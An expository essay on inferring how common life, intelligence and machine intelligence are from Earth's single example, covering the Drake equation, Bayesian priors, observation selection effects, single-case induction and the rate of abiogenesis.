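# Estimating how common life and intelligence are from one known case, biological and post-biological

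## The question and the probability it requires

Earth is the only place known to have life, and every known intelligence either evolved there or runs on machines that people built there. How far anyone can generalise from this single case is partly a question for astrobiology, the study of how life begins and where it may exist, and partly one of probability. Answering it requires separate estimates of how common life, evolved intelligence and post-biological intelligence are. Post-biological intelligence means intelligence that runs on built rather than evolved hardware and descends, directly or indirectly, from a biological species.

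### The known case

Earth has millions of species, but they count as one case here because all known life descends from a last universal common ancestor. *The last universal common ancestor between ancient Earth chemistry and the onset* (Weiss, Preiner and colleagues, 2018) places this ancestor at the beginning of Darwinian evolution. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact* lists the shared chemistry that is evidence for common ancestry: the universal genetic code, the machinery for making proteins, the common handedness of the amino acids, and the use of one molecule, ATP, as an energy currency. Common ancestry does not quite prove a single origin. *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* points out that life could have begun on Earth more than once, with only one lineage surviving. Nobody has found a trace of another lineage,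 however.

No one has confirmed life beyond Earth. Space Daily's *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* (2026) describes two candidates: a Martian rock with features that living things may have produced, and disputed chemistry on K2-18 b, a planet 124 light-years away.

One species on Earth has developed advanced technology, and that species has built artificial intelligence. To the extent that present AI systems are intelligent, they meet the definition of post-biological intelligence. But there is no case yet of an AI system outlasting its makers or keeping itself running without them.

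### From habitable sites to machines

The three estimates are links in a chain. It starts with the sites where life could begin, meaning planets or moons with suitable conditions. At some fraction of them abiogenesis occurs, which is the origin of life from non-living matter. Some fraction of the living sites produce an intelligent species, and some fraction of those species produce post-biological intelligence. If N is the number of sites, the expected number on which the whole sequence takes place is:

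N × P(life) × P(intelligence, given life) × P(post-biological intelligence, given intelligence)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the step before it. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) explains the arithmetic with birthplaces. The proportion of all people who were born in Sydney equals the proportion born in Australia multiplied by the proportion of people born in Australia who were born in Sydney.

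The best-known chain of this kind is the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations the Galaxy contains. It multiplies seven quantities:

- the rate at which stars form
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of potentially habitable planets per star
- the fraction of those planets on which complex life develops
- the fraction of life-bearing planets that develop intelligence
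- the fraction of those on which observable technology develops
- the average time for which such a civilisation lasts.

Most users of the Drake equation have had biological civilisations in mind. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, added a second version for artificial intelligence. In that version, an intelligent species must also build a machine intelligence that can communicate across interstellar space. De Visscher assumed that this step is as selective as the previous one, in which the species itself learns to communicate across interstellar space. If one intelligent species in ten learns to do this, one in a hundred builds a machine intelligence that can.

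Because the chain is a product, one very small factor is enough to make the result small. If there are 100 billion sites, life begins on one in a thousand, intelligence follows on one in a thousand of those, and one intelligent species in ten has post-biological successors, then the expected number of sites that complete the sequence is 10,000. If life instead begins on one site in a trillion and the other fractions stay the same, the expected number falls to 0.00001, so almost certainly no site completes the sequence.

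The product also counts origins rather than individuals or civilisations alive at one time. A lineage that lasts a billion years or spreads to other stars could include a great many minds and still be one origin. The last term of the Drake equation, duration, accounts for part of this difference.

### Possibility, rate and existence somewhere

"Is there life elsewhere?" can mean three questions with different answers: whether life elsewhere is possible, how often life arises per site, and whether it arises anywhere else at all.

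Our one case shows, or very nearly shows, that life and evolved intelligence can arise. We still have to assume that they could also arise elsewhere. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) calls this the Weak Copernican Principle, which holds that the processes that produced us have a non-zero probability of occurring independently elsewhere. This is a modest claim, since a probability of one in 10^50 is also non-zero. The principle of mediocrity makes a much stronger claim, about the rate. It assumes that our own case is typical of its kind unless there is evidence otherwise.

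The rate is the chance p that a given site bears life. Whether life exists anywhere depends on both p and the number of sites, N. If the sites are independent, the chance that none of them bears life is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, put the number of planets in the Milky Way at about 10^11 or more. Estimates of how many are habitable range from a handful to nearly all. The table uses the high end, 10^11 sites.

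| Chance of life per site | Expected number of living sites | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | practically 1 |
| 1 in 10^9 | 100 | practically 1 |
| 1 in 10^11 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first two rows life is certain to exist somewhere, although it is a million times rarer in the second. The answer to the third question also depends on the region considered. If the chance of life per site is one in 10^13, the Milky Way would probably have no life, but 10^22 sites would include about a billion planets with life. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) reports an estimate based on roughly 10^22 sites, which implies that humanity is probably the only civilisation in the cosmos if the chance of one arising on a habitable planet is below 10^-22.

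So a large number of planets does not by itself make life common, as Balbi and Lingam stress, because p could be arbitrarily small without contradicting anything now known. Life on Earth settles the third question in its literal form, since life does exist somewhere. The rate is still unknown, so we don't know whether life exists anywhere else.

### Bayes's rule

Estimating a rate from a single case requires reasoning from an observation back to what might have produced it. Laplace (1902) called this "passing from events to causes" in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of an early nineteenth-century work. Bayes's rule is the tool for this reasoning.

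Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrates the rule with a barn that is losing wheat. Theory A blames mice, theory B blames rats, and at the outset they seem equally plausible. Each therefore has a prior of one half, a prior being the probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence in question is counted. The investigator sets a trap and catches a mouse. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Carter gives no figures, but suppose that nine in ten of the animals in the barn are mice if theory A is right, and one in ten if theory B is right. The likelihoods are then 0.9 and 0.1. Their ratio, 9, is the Bayes factor, by which the odds between the two theories are multiplied:

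P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Here E is the evidence, and P(A | E) is the probability of A given E. The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the right side is the Bayes factor times the odds before it. The odds on mice go from 1:1 to 9:1, or a probability of 90%.

A prior often comes from a base rate, which is the frequency of a feature in a population. If one in 200 cars of a certain model has faulty brakes, then one in 200 is a sensible first estimate of the probability that a particular car of that model has them. The population is called the reference class, and there is usually more than one candidate. A ten-year-old car of that model also belongs to the class of all cars and the class of all ten-year-old cars, and the rate of faulty brakes may differ between them.

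There is no base rate for life, because calculating a frequency requires a count over many sites. The reference class is also unclear. Balbi and Lingam ask whether humanity should count as a sample from all intelligent observers, all habitable planets, or some other set. The Galaxy may have only one intelligent species, in which case calling humanity typical of that set is uninformative. Using a wider set, such as all inhabited planets, does not help much, since nobody knows how many members it has either.

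### One living site, found in two ways

Now suppose p itself is unknown, and an astronomer starts with a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1. The expected value of p is then 1/2. The astronomer examines one site chosen at random and finds life.

If the true chance is p, the probability of this finding is p, so the likelihood is p. The finding therefore makes high values of p more probable and low values less probable. The Bayes factor for p = 0.9 over p = 0.1, for example, is 9, as it was in the barn example. Multiplying the uniform prior by p and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives a density of 2p. The new expected value of p is the integral of p × 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

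This is the simplest case of Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has occurred n times in n trials, and the prior was uniform, the probability that it will occur next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For n = 1 that is 2/3. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again tomorrow. The rule assumes that we know only how many times the event has occurred, and nothing about what causes it. Laplace added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

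The uniform prior also heavily favors common life over rare life. Before any evidence, it gives only a 1% probability that p is below one in a hundred. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008), an earlier paper by Brewer, makes this objection, and much of the literature instead uses priors that spread the probability over many powers of ten. This section uses the uniform prior because it makes the arithmetic easy.

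The 2/3 depends on choosing the site at random, and nobody chose Earth at random. Balbi and Lingam describe an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportion. One person draws balls while another sleeps, and wakes the sleeper only when the first white ball appears. The sleeper will see a white ball on waking whether the urn holds mostly white balls or hardly any, provided it holds at least one. The likelihood is therefore flat, meaning it is the same for nearly every value of p, so every Bayes factor is 1 and the expected value of p stays at 1/2.

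The sleeper learns that at least one of N trials succeeded, which has likelihood 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a uniform prior, the expected value of p is then (N + 3)/(2(N + 2)). For one site, this is 2/3, Laplace's figure, because a lone site that turns out to be living is as informative as a random draw. For ten sites it is 0.54, and for a thousand it is 0.5005, close to the prior mean of 0.5.

Carter's barn example has the same problem. If the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, too small for a rat, the first animal caught will be a mouse on either theory, unless mice are very rare, and the odds stay at 1:1. Carter considers life on Earth to be evidence of this sort, because the first planet any observers can study is their own, which must have life.

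This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. More reports of the same kind would not remove it. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Nick Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent being in the cosmos by telepathy whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them answer yes, but unless we know both how many replied and how many planets there are, their answers give us no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily. Bostrom adds that if a hypothesis makes life so improbable that it would be unlikely to arise anywhere, our existence counts against it. In the calculation of Brewer and colleagues, our existence favours values of p above about 1/N but gives little reason to prefer any one of those values over another.

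The effect differs between steps. People would always find themselves on a planet with life and intelligence, but not necessarily on one where anyone ever built an intelligent machine.

Not everyone accepts that the flat likelihood is right for Earth. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that before life began, Earth was indistinguishable from any other lifeless Earth-like planet and can represent them. If so, what happened next is informative, though it is still a single data point. Competing rules for reasoning from one's own existence, chiefly the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, can also give different likelihoods for the same facts.

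### The main positions

Carter holds that we cannot tell from life on Earth alone whether life is common or rare, so any estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Others apply the principle of mediocrity and expect life to be common wherever conditions resemble Earth's. Some who accept that life may be common think that intelligence is rare, because it requires one or more hard steps, evolutionary changes that are expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The historian of science Steven Dick argues that cultural evolution may have led to a universe "in which machines are the predominant intelligence" (quoted in Ćirković and Bradbury, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*). Others object that a mind may depend on being made of living material, and the usual reply is that a system's organisation matters and its material does not.

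## When one example supports a general claim

If Carter is right, life on Earth is almost no evidence about how often life arises, but it could still be good evidence about what life is like where it does arise. Organisms on Earth consist of carbon compounds, share a genetic code and evolve by natural selection. Expecting organisms elsewhere to have the same features means generalizing from one example, and such generalizations range from some of the safest inferences in science to worthless ones.

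### Mill's question

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction", while in other cases a vast number is not. Induction here means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, people accept that every sample will have them, even if the chemist has examined only one. If they hesitate, it is because the chemist may have made a mistake, not because one experiment is too few. But Mill thought that all the crows on record, every one of them black, would not outweigh one reliable witness's report of catching a grey crow in some unexplored region.

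Mill's own answer is that we learn from other kinds of things how far to trust a pattern in one kind. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they met black ones. They had much the same evidence that all people's heads grow above their shoulders, although the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported otherwise. Yet a black swan was easier to believe in than a man with his head beneath his shoulders, because experience had already shown that animals vary more in colour than in the arrangement of their main organs.

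Mill also held that a lack of counterexamples supports a general claim only if we have reason to believe we would have come across any that existed. Europeans had no such reason with swans, and we have none with life, since nobody has looked closely at more than a handful of worlds.

### The element, the bird and the tribe

People without training in logic seem to reason much as Mill described. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues asked 46 psychology students, most of whom had never taken a college statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island and finding an invented element called floridium, an invented bird called the shreeble, and a tribe called the Barratos. Some students read about one example of each, some about three and some about 20. In every case, the floridium burned with a green flame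 and conducted electricity, the shreebles were blue and nested in eucalyptus trees, and the tribesmen were brown and obese. The students then estimated what percentage of the island's floridium, shreebles and male Barratos had each property, and explained their guesses.

The most common estimate was 100% for both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos, even from a single sample. Students gave lower estimates than these for the other three properties, even after reading about 20 samples. A larger sample clearly raised the estimates only for obesity. The effect for the colour of the shreebles was smaller and could have been chance.

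The students' explanations fit this pattern. The table groups students by whether they mentioned that the kind was uniform or that it varied. It leaves out those who gave another reason or only restated the sample.

| Property | Students citing uniformity | Their average estimate | Students citing variation | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
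| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Barratos are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

In every row, the students who expected uniformity gave the higher estimate. All the students had the same samples, so the difference came from what they already believed about elements, birds and tribes.

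The experiment does not test whether those beliefs were right, and people can misjudge how uniform a kind is. Nisbett and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students at Princeton and Rutgers watched one student make a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and then guessed what 100 others had chosen. They generalised more readily when they thought the student came from the other university, probably because they knew how varied the students at their own university were. A kind can therefore seem uniform merely because it is unfamiliar, and extraterrestrial life is entirely unfamiliar to us.

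### Facts that license an inference

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, answers Mill's question with two arguments of identical form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The bismuth argument is so secure that chemistry textbooks rely on it, but the wax argument is weak. This is because all samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. In Norton's view, inductive inferences are justified by background facts like these, not by their form. Since the facts differ from one subject to another, he concludes that "all induction is local".

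Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform kinds would not repair it, because the restriction is circular. Unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax, calling a kind "uniform" can only mean that the rule works for it. Assuming that nature as a whole is uniform does not help either, because nature is uniform only in some respects, and we would still need to know which.

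Norton's later book *The Material Theory of Induction* applies the idea to Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie processed tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few decigrams of radium. She reported that the few crystals of radium chloride this yielded looked exactly like crystals of barium chloride, and she meant this of radium chloride in general. Chemists accepted the generalisation at once because they already knew that a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, and that chemically similar salts tend to form similar crystals. They also knew that the inference might fail, because some substances crystallise in more than one form, as carbon does in graphite and diamond.

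Curie also needed the right description of what she saw. Salt crystals belong to the cubic system, which means that they have three perpendicular axes of equal length. That description covers both the cubes that common salt normally forms and the octahedra it can form in the presence of urea, so it holds generally, while "all salt crystals are cubes" is false. Crystallographers took generations to find descriptions that generalise in this way.

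### How much one case should count

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turn the same idea into a calculation. They start from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each bag is either all black or all white. One black marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the whole bag is black. If the earlier bags had held mixtures, one marble would be weak evidence about the rest of its bag. The model is hierarchical because it has probabilities at two levels, one for the contents of each bag and one for how uniform bags are in general. Experience with earlier bags changes the probabilities for uniformity, and these determine how strong the evidence from one new marble is.

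Kemp and colleagues applied the model to a version of the island experiment. They gave it data on 20 tribes of 20 members each. All members of a tribe had the same skin colour, but the tribes' obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. Given a single brown, obese member of a new tribe, the model estimated that 99% of the tribe was brown. Its estimate for obesity stayed much closer to the average of 25%. A simpler model that could not learn about uniformity from the earlier tribes gave 75% for skin colour, and would have given the same figure for obesity.

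The effect is easy to see in a simplified case. Suppose that across many kinds, half of all samples have some feature. Let α measure how much samples of the same kind differ from one another. In this model, α works like a number of imaginary earlier samples, half of which had the feature. After n real samples that all have it, the expected share of the kind with the feature is:

(α/2 + n) / (α + n)

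The first real sample far outweighs the imaginary ones if α is tiny, but has little effect if α is large. With α = 2 and one sample, the formula gives 2/3, which is Laplace's answer for one living site chosen at random. The table compares a very uniform kind with a variable one.

| Samples, all with the feature | Uniform kind (α = 0.02) | Variable kind (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
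| 1 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |

One sample of the uniform kind supports a stronger conclusion than 20 samples of the variable kind. Reaching 0.99 with the variable kind would take 980 samples. The chemist's new substance is like the uniform kind, and crows are like the variable kind.

Now suppose we don't know whether the kind is uniform or variable, and think the two equally likely. The first sample has the feature with probability 1/2 in either case, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the sample is no evidence about how variable the kind is. The expected share is 0.76, halfway between 0.99 for a uniform kind and 0.52 for a variable one. A second independent sample would be evidence about variability. The odds on the uniform kind would rise by a factor of about 1.9 if it had the feature too, and the odds on the variable kind would rise by a factor of about 49 if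 it didn't.

Kemp and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated drawing 64 marbles from bags that each held a single colour. Drawing two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the best evidence that bags in general are uniform, while drawing one from each of 64 bags gave none.

Norton rejects this sort of calculation as a general account of induction. Chemists had no value for α, and any prior probability for Curie's generalisation would have been "plucked from the air". A Bayesian could put the known regularity of crystals into the prior and get the right answer, but Norton thinks this adds only an illusion of precision. His objection is a serious one for life on Earth, because nobody has an observed value of α in that case either. The figure of 0.76 above is just the assumption of even odds in another form. Still, on both accounts, one sample supports a general claim only to the extent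 that we know from other evidence how uniform the kind is.

### One draw from millions of species

All known organisms inherited the genetic code from their last universal common ancestor, so finding it in one more species is no further evidence that life elsewhere has it. In the variable kind above, treating a million species as independent samples would wrongly raise the expected share from 0.52 to 0.99999.

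Features that evolved after life began can provide more than one example. If several lineages evolved eyes separately, that is some evidence that eyes are a common outcome of evolution, although the lineages all started with the same kind of cells and the same biochemistry. The debate over how rare intelligence is depends partly on whether it also evolved more than once.

Some philosophers deny that Earth's life is a sample of a kind. They regard it as an individual, a single family tree with a beginning in time. On this view, the features that Earth's organisms share are family traits, and their being common here gives no reason to expect them in unrelated life.

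In *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, the philosopher Carol Cleland discusses the N = 1 problem of biology, the usual name for the lack of a second sample of life. A single sample could be typical, but Cleland gives reasons to suspect that this one is not. Biochemists have established that life could differ at least modestly from known life in its molecules, but they do not know how large the differences could be. Much of biology also rests on what Cleland calls "an unrepresentative subsample of a single example of life", because most theories of life since Aristotle have started from plants and animals. These are specialised and evolved late, while bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled microbes, are far older and more diverse.

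Biologists cannot yet tell which features of known organisms are universal and which are accidents of one history. Cleland argues that to find out, they need examples of natural life with a separate origin. Such life might exist on another world, or on Earth as unrecognised microbes. A fixed definition of life could hinder the search, because it would be based on familiar organisms and might exclude unfamiliar ones. Cleland recommends tentative criteria for picking out things that resemble known life in some respects and differ from it in unexpected ways.

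Cleland still has not given up on a general theory of life. Many philosophers of biology have, because biologists keep finding exceptions to proposed laws of life. They conclude that living things have no common nature of the sort that water has. Cleland's earlier article, *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013), calls that conclusion premature. The book adds that it could be self-fulfilling, since people are unlikely to find a theory if they stop looking for one. It also compares biology with physics and chemistry, where general theories came only after people replaced the wrong basic concepts. Newton needed the concept of inertia, and chemists had to stop thinking of water as an element.

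Other philosophers think that part of a universal biology can be worked out without a second sample. They accept a general claim if its justification relies on geometry, physics, chemistry or the principles of evolution, and not on facts peculiar to the history of life on Earth. One example is the limit on cell size. A sphere of radius r has a surface area of 4πr² and a volume of 4πr³/3, so its surface area per unit of volume is 3/r, which halves when the radius doubles. A cell takes in nutrients through its surface and uses them throughout its volume, so beyond a certain size it will starve unless it has some special means of supply. This should hold for any cell in a similar medium, whatever its chemistry.

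Defenders of universal biology also point to problems that all life has to solve, such as surviving radiation and passing on inherited information accurately. If such a problem has only a few possible solutions, the same ones should turn up repeatedly. This argument depends on knowing that the solutions are few. Geometry shows this for cell size, but we have no comparable proof for most features of life. Engineers and chemists can rule out some solutions, but organisms with a different origin might use others that nobody has thought of.

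### Natural selection, carbon and the genetic code

We have a strong reason to expect natural selection elsewhere, and it hardly depends on evidence from Earth. If things reproduce and inherit differences that affect how well they reproduce, the more successful variants will tend to become more common, whatever the things are made of. But it is uncertain whether everything worth calling life reproduces with inherited variation. Many definitions of life require it, which makes "all life is subject to natural selection" nearly true by definition. Cleland thinks these definitions owe more to Aristotle's picture of life, in which nutrition and reproduction are the basic functions, than to any discovery about life in general.

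The case for carbon comes from chemistry. On any planet, carbon atoms would readily bond to one another and to other elements, forming a huge range of large molecules. This is the kind of background fact that Norton asks for, and it supports the claim better than any count of carbon-based species. But it does not show that life must be based on carbon. In *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, a chapter of the same book, Cleland (2019) notes that astrobiologists have explored how compounds of other elements might carry out metabolism and reproduction under conditions unlike those of the early Earth. Defining life as carbon-based would not settle the question, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on life notes, it would rule out silicon-based life by fiat.

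The genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate DNA or RNA sequences into the amino acids of proteins, is the weakest of the three. If chemistry had forced this code on every lineage, sharing it would be poor evidence of common ancestry. Treating it as good evidence assumes that unrelated lineages would probably not have arrived at the same code. So the stronger this evidence is, the less reason there is to expect the code on other planets. Selection might favour codes that limit the damage from errors, but that would be a reason to expect codes with that property, not this particular code.

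As with Curie's crystals, whether one example supports a general claim depends heavily on how the example is described. "All life uses this genetic code" is probably too specific to be true, while "All life stores inherited information somehow" is probably true but not very informative. The claims worth testing lie in between, for example that inherited information is always stored in long molecules built from a few kinds of unit. Crystallographers eventually learned which descriptions of one crystal sample apply to the rest, but biologists have no such guide for life.

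### Is intelligence biological because every evolved example is?

One could argue in the same way that intelligence is biological, because every evolved example of it is. The examples might include apes, crows and octopuses as well as humans. All of them are made of living cells, a trait they inherited from the same distant ancestor. Even if intelligence evolved separately in several of these lineages, they count as only one sample of what intelligent things are made of.

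The word "evolved" causes a worse problem. Intelligence that evolves in organisms is biological whether or not machines can be intelligent. The probability that every evolved example is biological is therefore 1 under either hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 1. Similarly, a survey of wild plants could not show that a species never grows in gardens.

Dropping the word "evolved" brings artificial intelligence into the sample. If some present AI systems count as intelligent, they are already counterexamples, like Mill's grey crow. Denying that they are intelligent only because they are not alive would assume the argument's conclusion. The long record before computers doesn't help, because nobody could have built an intelligent machine in, say, the eighteenth century, and we should expect to find none in that period on either view. Mill's condition also fails for the rest of the universe, where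 machine intelligences could exist that we haven't noticed.

The inference is good only if some fact ties intelligence to living material, as the nature of an element ties bismuth to its melting point. Some philosophers and biologists think there is such a fact and have arguments for it that do not rest on counting examples.

The known case fits a narrower claim, that biological intelligence comes first wherever intelligence appears, and there is also a reason to expect this. Someone has to build a machine, so the first intelligence in any lineage must have arisen without a builder, and evolution is the only process known to produce intelligence that way. The claim leaves open how often intelligent machines follow and how many of them there are.

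## The view that one case says almost nothing

On this view, life on Earth proves that life is possible but provides almost no evidence of how often it begins. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* rejects the view but calls it generally accepted. If the view is right, any estimate of how many planets have life depends mostly on the prior.

### Carter's selection argument

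Carter compares two hypotheses: that life commonly develops on habitable planets, and that it is very rare even where conditions are good. In 1981, Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had already rejected the inference that life on Earth, the only clearly habitable planet anyone has observed, favours the first. He suggested calling this inference "the statistical fallacy".

Carter distinguishes the probability a theory gives a result in the abstract from the probability of that result given how the observers obtained it. Only the second belongs in Bayes's rule. Observers always find life on their own planet, so this second probability is 1 under both hypotheses and the odds do not change, as with the mousetrap.

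The argument applies only to an example that observers were bound to find. Carter says that finding a second case of life, on a randomly chosen habitable planet in our part of the Galaxy, would justify concluding that life is common. He also thought other facts about Earth were informative, and later in the same paper he used the timing of evolution to argue that life is probably rare.

The timing of life's origin might be informative too. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and life was present by roughly 3.8 billion years ago. If life hardly ever begins, it seems odd that it began here so soon.

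### The rate of abiogenesis

Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this argument with a simple model in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They treated abiogenesis as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a constant average rate. The rate, λ, is the average number of origins of life per billion years on a planet like the young Earth.

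To find the chance of life by time t, divide t into n short intervals, each with a chance λt/n of an origin. The chance that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The chance that life has begun is therefore:

P(life by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here t is the time since the planet became habitable, and the average waiting time is 1/λ. Suppose life on Earth began within 200 million years of the planet becoming habitable. The chance of this is 86% if λ is 10, but only one in 5,000 if λ is 0.001. Taken at face value, the early start favours the higher rate by a factor of more than 4,000.

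But there is a selection effect here too. Intelligent observers take a long time to evolve, so on a planet of Earth's age they can exist only if life began fairly early. Spiegel and Turner therefore ask how probable such an early start is, given that life began in time for observers to follow. In the set of inputs they call "optimistic", Earth became habitable 0.5 billion years after it formed, life was present by 0.7 billion years, and observers need at least one billion years to evolve. Life then had to begin by 3.5 billion years, which leaves a window of 3 billion years, and it did begin in the first 0.2 billion. The likelihood is:

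L(λ) = [1 − exp(−0.2λ)] / [1 − exp(−3λ)]

This is 0.86 for λ = 10 and 0.067 for λ = 0.001, so the Bayes factor between them has dropped from over 4,000 to 13.

Once life is rare, making it rarer hardly changes the result. If λ is so small that life would almost never begin twice on one planet, a single origin is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. The chance that it falls in the first fifteenth is 1/15, whether λ is 0.001 or 10^-20. If λ is very high, the chance of an early start is close to 1. The early start can therefore favour common life over rare life by a factor of 15 at most, and it gives no evidence on whether life is rare or extremely rare.

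A factor of 15 is still some evidence. On one conventional scale, a factor below 10 gives no strong reason to prefer either hypothesis, and Spiegel and Turner call 15 borderline. The factor also depends on the dates. If life took up to 800 million years to appear and observers need at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, the window shrinks to 900 million years and the factor falls to 1.1. With the original window and life beginning within 10 million years, the factor would be 300, but Spiegel and Turner know of no direct evidence for so fast a start.

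### Three priors and their answers

Spiegel and Turner then combine this likelihood with each of three priors, all with an upper limit of 1,000 origins per billion years. The uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ranges of λ. The inverse-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ranges of the waiting time, 1/λ. The log-uniform prior gives equal probability to each factor of ten in λ. The last two also need a lower limit, 0.001 in the main example.

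Consider the probability that λ is below 1, so that life takes more than a billion years to begin on average. Under the log-uniform prior this is 50%, because three of the six factors of ten lie below 1. The average likelihood is 0.083 for those three and 0.823 for the three above. The posterior, which is the probability after the evidence, is:

(0.5 × 0.083) / (0.5 × 0.083 + 0.5 × 0.823) = 0.09

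The uniform prior gives only a 0.1% probability that λ is below 1. The average likelihoods are now 0.125 below 1 and 0.996 above it, because the uniform prior puts more weight on the higher rates in each range. The posterior is:

(0.001 × 0.125) / (0.001 × 0.125 + 0.999 × 0.996) = 0.0001

Spiegel and Turner report 12% for the log-uniform case, but their formula gives 9% with these inputs. The table shows all three priors, and its last column adds a hypothetical discovery of life on Mars.

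| Prior | P(λ below 1) before the evidence | After Earth's early start | After a second origin on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Inverse-uniform | 99.9% | 99.4% | 45% |

The evidence from Earth leaves someone with the uniform prior almost certain that life begins quickly, and someone with the inverse-uniform prior almost certain that it doesn't, as each already was beforehand.

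The rate and the waiting time are the same unknown described in two ways, so a distribution that is flat in one is steeply sloped in the other. Each of these priors can still look like a plain statement of ignorance, because a person who knows nothing about the rate or the waiting time might treat all its values alike. The uniform prior puts 90% of its probability on rates between 100 and 1,000 per billion years, while the inverse-uniform prior puts 90% on waiting times between 100 billion and 1,000 billion years.

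The log-uniform prior avoids this conflict, because a factor of ten in the rate is also a factor of ten in the waiting time. Spiegel and Turner consider it the most appropriate choice for people who don't know even the order of magnitude of λ. Its weakness is the lower limit. In the main example the limit is 0.001, a rate at which about one planet in 100 would develop life over 10 billion years, so really rare life is excluded from the start. The next table repeats the calculation for the much lower limits that Spiegel and Turner also used.

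| Lowest rate allowed | Roughly equivalent to | P(λ below 1) before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | life at one star in 200 | 50% | 9% |
| 10^-11 | life once in the Galaxy | 79% | 24% |
| 10^-22 | life once in the observable universe | 88% | 38% |

With the lowest limit, life's early start reduces the probability that λ is below 10^-11 from 44% to 18%, which is far from ruling out such low rates. At those rates, Earth would probably have the only life in the Galaxy.

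A second origin would be much better evidence. Spiegel and Turner imagine that life also began on Mars, within 500 million years of Mars becoming habitable. They assume that λ was the same on both planets and that no life travelled between them. Our existence required life on Earth but not on Mars, so the discovery needs no correction for selection, and the likelihood is multiplied by 1 − exp(−0.5λ). For small λ this factor is about 0.5λ, so it keeps falling as λ falls, whereas the likelihood from Earth alone levels off. As the first table shows, even someone who began with the inverse-uniform prior would then think λ slightly more likely than not to be above 1.

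### A hidden assumption

Before these calculations, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had used life's early start to conclude, with 95% confidence, that life begins on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer traced this result to their prior, whose effect they had not noticed.

Their model divided time into steps of 200 million years and gave life a chance q of starting in each. They used a uniform prior for q, which heavily favours common life over rare life. Brewer rewrote this prior in terms of the average waiting time, μ, which is roughly the length of a step divided by q. The prior is then proportional to 1/μ². Before any evidence, the probability that the average wait exceeds 200 billion years is only one in 1,000, and the probability that it exceeds 200 trillion years is one in a million.

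Brewer's own likelihood took life to have begun 0.25 billion years after Earth became suitable, 4.3 billion years before a present-day observer could look back on the whole period from its start:

L(μ) = (1/μ) exp(−0.25/μ) / [1 − exp(−4.3/μ)]

The likelihood peaks at an average wait of about 250 million years, where it is about six times its value for extremely long waits. Beyond a few billion years it is almost flat. The evidence is only 1.2 times as likely with an average wait of 10 billion years as with one of a trillion. If the prior is log-uniform and has no upper limit on the waiting time, this flat tail continues forever and the posterior probabilities cannot be made to add up to 1, so no one can state a range that contains μ with 95% probability. Lineweaver and Davis could state such a range only because their prior already made long waits improbable.

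Brewer and colleagues later compared this likelihood with a simplified version of David Kipping's. They found that the two are compatible and differ only in which facts they take as given. They also concluded that the early start does not rule out very rare life.

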